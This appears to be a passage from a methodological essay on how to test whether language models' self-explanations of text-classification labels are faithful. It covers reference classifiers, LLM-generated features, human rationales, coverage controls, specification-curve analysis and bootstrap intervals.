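One way to change the feature unit is to put "dull", "tedious" and "soporific" into one column, so that an explanation gets credit for any of them. This removes much of the penalty for paraphrasing. The groups need checking by hand, because software that groups words by the contexts they appear in often puts "good" and "bad" together.

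Changing the model family is harder. A fine-tuned encoder takes word order into account, but nobody can read contributions from its weights. The researcher has to estimate them with a method such as LIME, so a different result could come from the encoder or from LIME.

### Features that a language model writes

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* describes a readable reference that does not rely on word counts. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes-or-no features for a task, such as whether a news item contains sports terminology, and then answers them for every text. A logistic regression learns from the answers. The language model then receives the classifier's errors and replaces features that contribute little, for up to 15 rounds.

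| Accuracy (%) | TF-IDF | First ten features | Revised features | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| GoEmotions (7 emotions) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

A feature such as "the reviewer criticises the film" can be true of a review that says "not good" or opens with a sarcastic "great". A TF-IDF reference would wrongly count "good" and "great" as praise. If an asymmetry remained after switching to such features, lost negations and missing synonyms would be unlikely causes.

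But the new reference may share the explained model's mistakes. Suppose both language models miss the sarcasm in a review. The explained model labels the review positive and cites the reviewer's praise, and the model that answers the questions also records that the review contains praise. The explanation then gets full credit even though it rests on a misreading. Using a model from another developer and having people check a sample of the answers would reduce this risk, but language models are trained on much the same text and may still make the same errors.

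The choice of features is also unstable. On AG News, the revision kept only one of the ten original features, but accuracy hardly changed. An explanation could therefore cover most of one feature set and little of the other.

Some of the features also nearly repeat the label. Almost any explanation of the label "Sports" will mention something to do with sport, so high coverage of a feature about sports terminology means little. Matching an explanation to such a feature requires a judgement about meaning, and if another language model makes that judgement, its errors will affect the score.

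### Evidence that needs no classifier

Researchers can also ask people to mark the words in a text that justify its label, which are called human rationales. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, compared these with the words that four language models gave as reasons. The texts included 263 sentences from film reviews. About eight people marked each sentence, and the comparison used the words that at least half of them had chosen.

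Without a limit, one of the models returned about 80 percent of the words in a sentence, while people had marked about 30 percent. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, people mark 6, and a model returns 16 that include all 6. Coverage is perfect, but the model has hardly chosen anything. Brandl and Eberle therefore asked for no more words than people had marked and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

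κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the model and the people agree on 10 of the 20 words, 6 that both chose and 4 that neither chose. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, so κ = (0.50 − 0.38)/0.62 = 0.19.

On the English sentences, three of the models agreed moderately with people (kappa 0.53 to 0.60), and Mixtral agreed less (0.32 to 0.35). Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, agreed almost not at all with people or with the models' own explanations. Yet hiding the words people chose lowered the probability of the model's answer about as much as hiding the words chosen by the model or by relevance propagation, so word removal couldn't show which set of words best described the model. Part of the reason may be that the words with the highest relevance were usually in the instructions, not the text.

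Researchers would have to collect human rationales differently to use them for Δ*. Brandl and Eberle asked for an explanation only when the label was correct, so their data include no incorrect predictions to compare. For another set of sentences, the annotators received the correct label and marked only the words that supported it, but measuring contradicting coverage would require markings for every possible label. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that people often explain the same decision differently, so a single person's markings are a poor standard for subjective tasks.

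An explanation can agree with people without being faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make small edits to a text so that their own label for it would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits overlapped more with the words people had marked. But when the models had to name the key words before editing, the overlap with human markings rose while the edits changed the label less often.

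Changing the text and rerunning the explained model gives more direct evidence about that model. But the label can change for other reasons, so the test also needs runs on the unaltered text and on texts with harmless edits, such as a missing comma. In Patil's word-removal test, the label after removing supporting words differed from the label after removing random words in 7.3 percent of cases, but nobody knows how often it would have differed between two runs with the same words removed.

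Mayne and colleagues measured such randomness by asking two models the same questions many times and calculating how well an observer would do by always predicting the most common answer. This observer would achieve 77.8 percent of the possible improvement for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. With the models' explanations, the figure was about 35 percent for each, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

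### Controls for coverage

A coverage score of 0.50 can't be interpreted without knowing what an uninformative explanation would score. The numbers below are invented.

| What the researcher compares | Supporting coverage |
|---|---|
| Reference words with the model's explanation | 0.50 |
| Random words of similar frequency with the same explanation | 0.20 |
| Reference words with an explanation of another text that has the same label | 0.30 |
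| Reference words with another model's explanation of the same text and label | 0.47 |

The random words come from the same text, and each is about as common in the collection as the reference word it replaces. Frequency matters because TF-IDF gives more weight to rare words, such as names, which explanations tend to mention anyway. In the example, the explanation's coverage of the reference words is 0.30 higher than its coverage of the random ones. Calculating Δ* from this difference also removes coverage that comes from simply quoting a lot of the text.

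Swapping explanations between texts shows how much coverage comes from stock phrases, such as "The reviewer praises the great acting", which would suit thousands of positive reviews. If a text's own explanation scores 0.50 and a borrowed one scores 0.30, only 0.20 of the original score depends on the text. The two explanations should have the same length and justify the same label.

Another control trains the reference on the same texts with randomly shuffled labels, so that its coefficients contain no information about the task. A clear asymmetry that persists over many shuffles must come from the procedure. However, this control would miss the problem with signing features against the reference's own prediction, which arises only if the two models agree more often when the explained model is right. A reference trained on shuffled labels agrees about equally often whether the explained model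 is right or wrong, so the asymmetry disappears and the flawed procedure seems sound.

Explanations written by a different model would expose that flaw. The other model receives the text and DeepSeek-R1's label, but no information about how DeepSeek-R1 chose the label, and writes a justification. If its explanations have the same Δ*, the asymmetry is not evidence about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

Mayne and colleagues ran a similar control in their prediction test, replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows, for each kind of explanation, how much of the possible improvement in guessing it provided.

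| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and no confidence interval included zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from another model that had only the question and happened to give the same answer provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Without this control, one could easily credit the whole benefit to self-knowledge.

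For coverage, giving the other model the label is better than looking for a model that chose the same one. Two models that independently make the same mistake may have misread the text in the same way, which would make their explanations similar.

The remaining control is for texts with mixed evidence. The researcher groups the texts by the probability the reference assigns to the explained model's label, calculates Δ* within each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its number of incorrect predictions. In the earlier example with clear and mixed reviews, this reduces Δ* from 0.33 to zero, because all errors were on mixed reviews, where correct and incorrect predictions had the same coverage.

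Groups that contain only correct or only incorrect predictions drop out of the calculation, and the study should report how many texts this removes. If the asymmetry disappears within groups, contradicting coverage may still help find wrong labels, but the reference's probability would probably find them just as well without any explanation.

### Reporting 216 analyses

Even with a fixed claim and good controls, several choices about the reference and the scoring remain open. A modest grid might look like this:

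| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Logistic, hinge | 2 |
| Penalty | Best on held-out texts, ten times stronger, ten times weaker | 3 |
| Stop words | Keep, remove | 2 |
| Feature unit | Words, words and pairs, groups of synonyms | 3 |
| Depth | Top 3, 5 or 7 features | 3 |
| Matching | Token, exact | 2 |

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 analyses of each collection. The analyses need only 36 trained classifiers, since depth and matching don't affect training. Patil's two losses, three depths and two matching rules cover at most 12 of the 216. The grid sets the penalty separately for each loss because values of C aren't comparable between losses.

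Specification-curve analysis reports many such results together. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2019) describe three steps: list the analyses that are justified, valid and not redundant, plot their results, and test them jointly. They applied it to three published findings and found one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. Multiverse analysis is a closely related method, and many researchers use that name for both. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) introduced it to machine learning and found that claims about which training algorithm works best depended heavily on the learning rate, the size of each training step.

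The upper part of the plot shows the estimates in order of size, and marks below each estimate show which options produced it. If the marks for the logistic and hinge losses are spread evenly from left to right, the loss hardly matters. If all the marks for synonym groups are at the low end, the feature unit matters a great deal. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) used such a plot to show that an earlier study's outcome depended strongly on how the researchers modelled time.

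Only equally good options belong in the same grid. Linde and colleagues distinguish three kinds of options, following *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021): options that are equally good, options of which one is better or answers a different question, and options whose merits are uncertain. The label used for signing changes the question, so each label needs its own analysis. A classifier that fails the accuracy requirement should be left out. If it's unclear whether synonym groups measure the same thing as single words, their results should go in a separate plot.

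Adding near-duplicate settings to the grid can make a result look more robust than it is. Linde and colleagues imagine someone who calculates the average of a billion numbers a million times, each time leaving out a different number close to the average. All the results agree, but comparing them tests nothing. Adding twenty nearly equal penalties to the grid above would have the same effect.

The 216 analyses are not independent either, since they use the same texts, labels and explanations. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, they would provide only about as much evidence as 1.1 independent analyses. Positive results in all 216 may therefore be hardly stronger evidence than one positive result.

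A joint test can take this into account. The researcher shuffles which predictions are marked correct, uses that same shuffle to recalculate all 216 values of Δ*, and records their median. Sharing the shuffle keeps the results as closely related as in the real data. Repeating the procedure 1,000 times shows how large the median gets by chance. The test only accounts for chance, so a flawed signing rule could still produce a very small p-value.

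### Retraining the reference inside the bootstrap

The intervals also need to include the uncertainty in the reference. Each round of the bootstrap would go as follows:

1. Draw a new sample of training texts, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the vocabulary and TF-IDF values.
2. Train all 36 classifiers on this sample.
3. Draw a new sample from the separate set of texts that the explained model labelled.
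4. Select and sign the features, match them to the explanations, and calculate all 216 values of Δ*.

After several hundred rounds, the middle 95 percent of the values for each analysis form its interval. Because all the analyses in a round use the same samples, the researcher can subtract one analysis's value from another's in each round to get an interval for the difference. This is the right way to compare logistic regression with an SVM, since much of their error is shared and cancels out in the subtraction.

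Suppose resampling only the labelled texts gives a standard error of 0.010, and retraining the reference adds an independent error of 0.015. The combined standard error is √(0.010² + 0.015²) ≈ 0.018, so the confidence interval widens from about ±0.02 to ±0.035.

Resampling can distort the result in two ways. When the researcher tunes the penalty, all copies of a text must stay on the same side of each split between training and test data, or the classifier will be tested on texts it has trained on. A resampled training set contains only about 63 percent of the distinct texts in the original, so the classifiers will be slightly less accurate and will lose some rare words.

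At the training times Cunha and colleagues measured on AG News, 100 rounds with 18 classifiers of each kind would take about 285 hours, or 12 days, on one desktop processor. Several processors could share the work, which requires no further calls to the explained model. The intervals would still leave out random variation in the explanations, because measuring it requires several explanations per text.

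### Reporting size, and a rule for dependence

A report that every analysis is positive can hide large differences. Suppose all 216 values of Δ* are positive, but the medians for the three feature units are as follows:

| Feature unit | Median Δ* | Ratio to single words |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Words and pairs | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Groups of synonyms | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Three quarters of the asymmetry disappears when an explanation gets credit for synonyms. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) shows such changes with specification curves that plot each estimate as a ratio to the published one. Counting results separately for each option also helps. In another reanalysis, Linde and colleagues tested whether children with similar levels of helpful behaviour spend more time together. With one measure of similarity, 41 of 162 analyses clearly supported this, and with the other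 only 6 of 162 did. Reporting only the combined count, 47 of 324, would have hidden this difference.

Before looking at the results, the researcher should decide how small an asymmetry would still matter and how large a change in size would alter the conclusion. A factor of 1.5 is a reasonable default for the change. A finding then depends on the reference if switching between two references that both meet the selection criteria does any of the following, and the interval for the difference between them excludes zero:

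- It reverses the sign of Δ* or moves it below the smallest size that matters.
- It changes Δ* by more than the chosen factor.
- It reverses a comparison that the conclusion relies on, such as a larger asymmetry for news than for film reviews.

If the intervals are too wide to rule out such a change, whether the finding depends on the reference remains undecided. If they rule it out, the finding is stable for the kinds of reference tested, which the report should name.

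By this rule, the size of Patil's asymmetry on AG News probably depends on the reference. It is 1.7 times as large with the SVM as with logistic regression, and the SVM's interval, 0.243 to 0.287, lies above the logistic regression value of about 0.155. But that interval doesn't include variation from retraining, and Patil gives no interval for the difference. The ratio is 1.4 on IMDB, just under the threshold, and 1.1 on WikiOntology. The asymmetry is positive with both classifiers on all three collections, so its sign is stable for linear classifiers that use TF-IDF features. We don't know whether it would stay positive with synonym groups, features written by a language model or human rationales.
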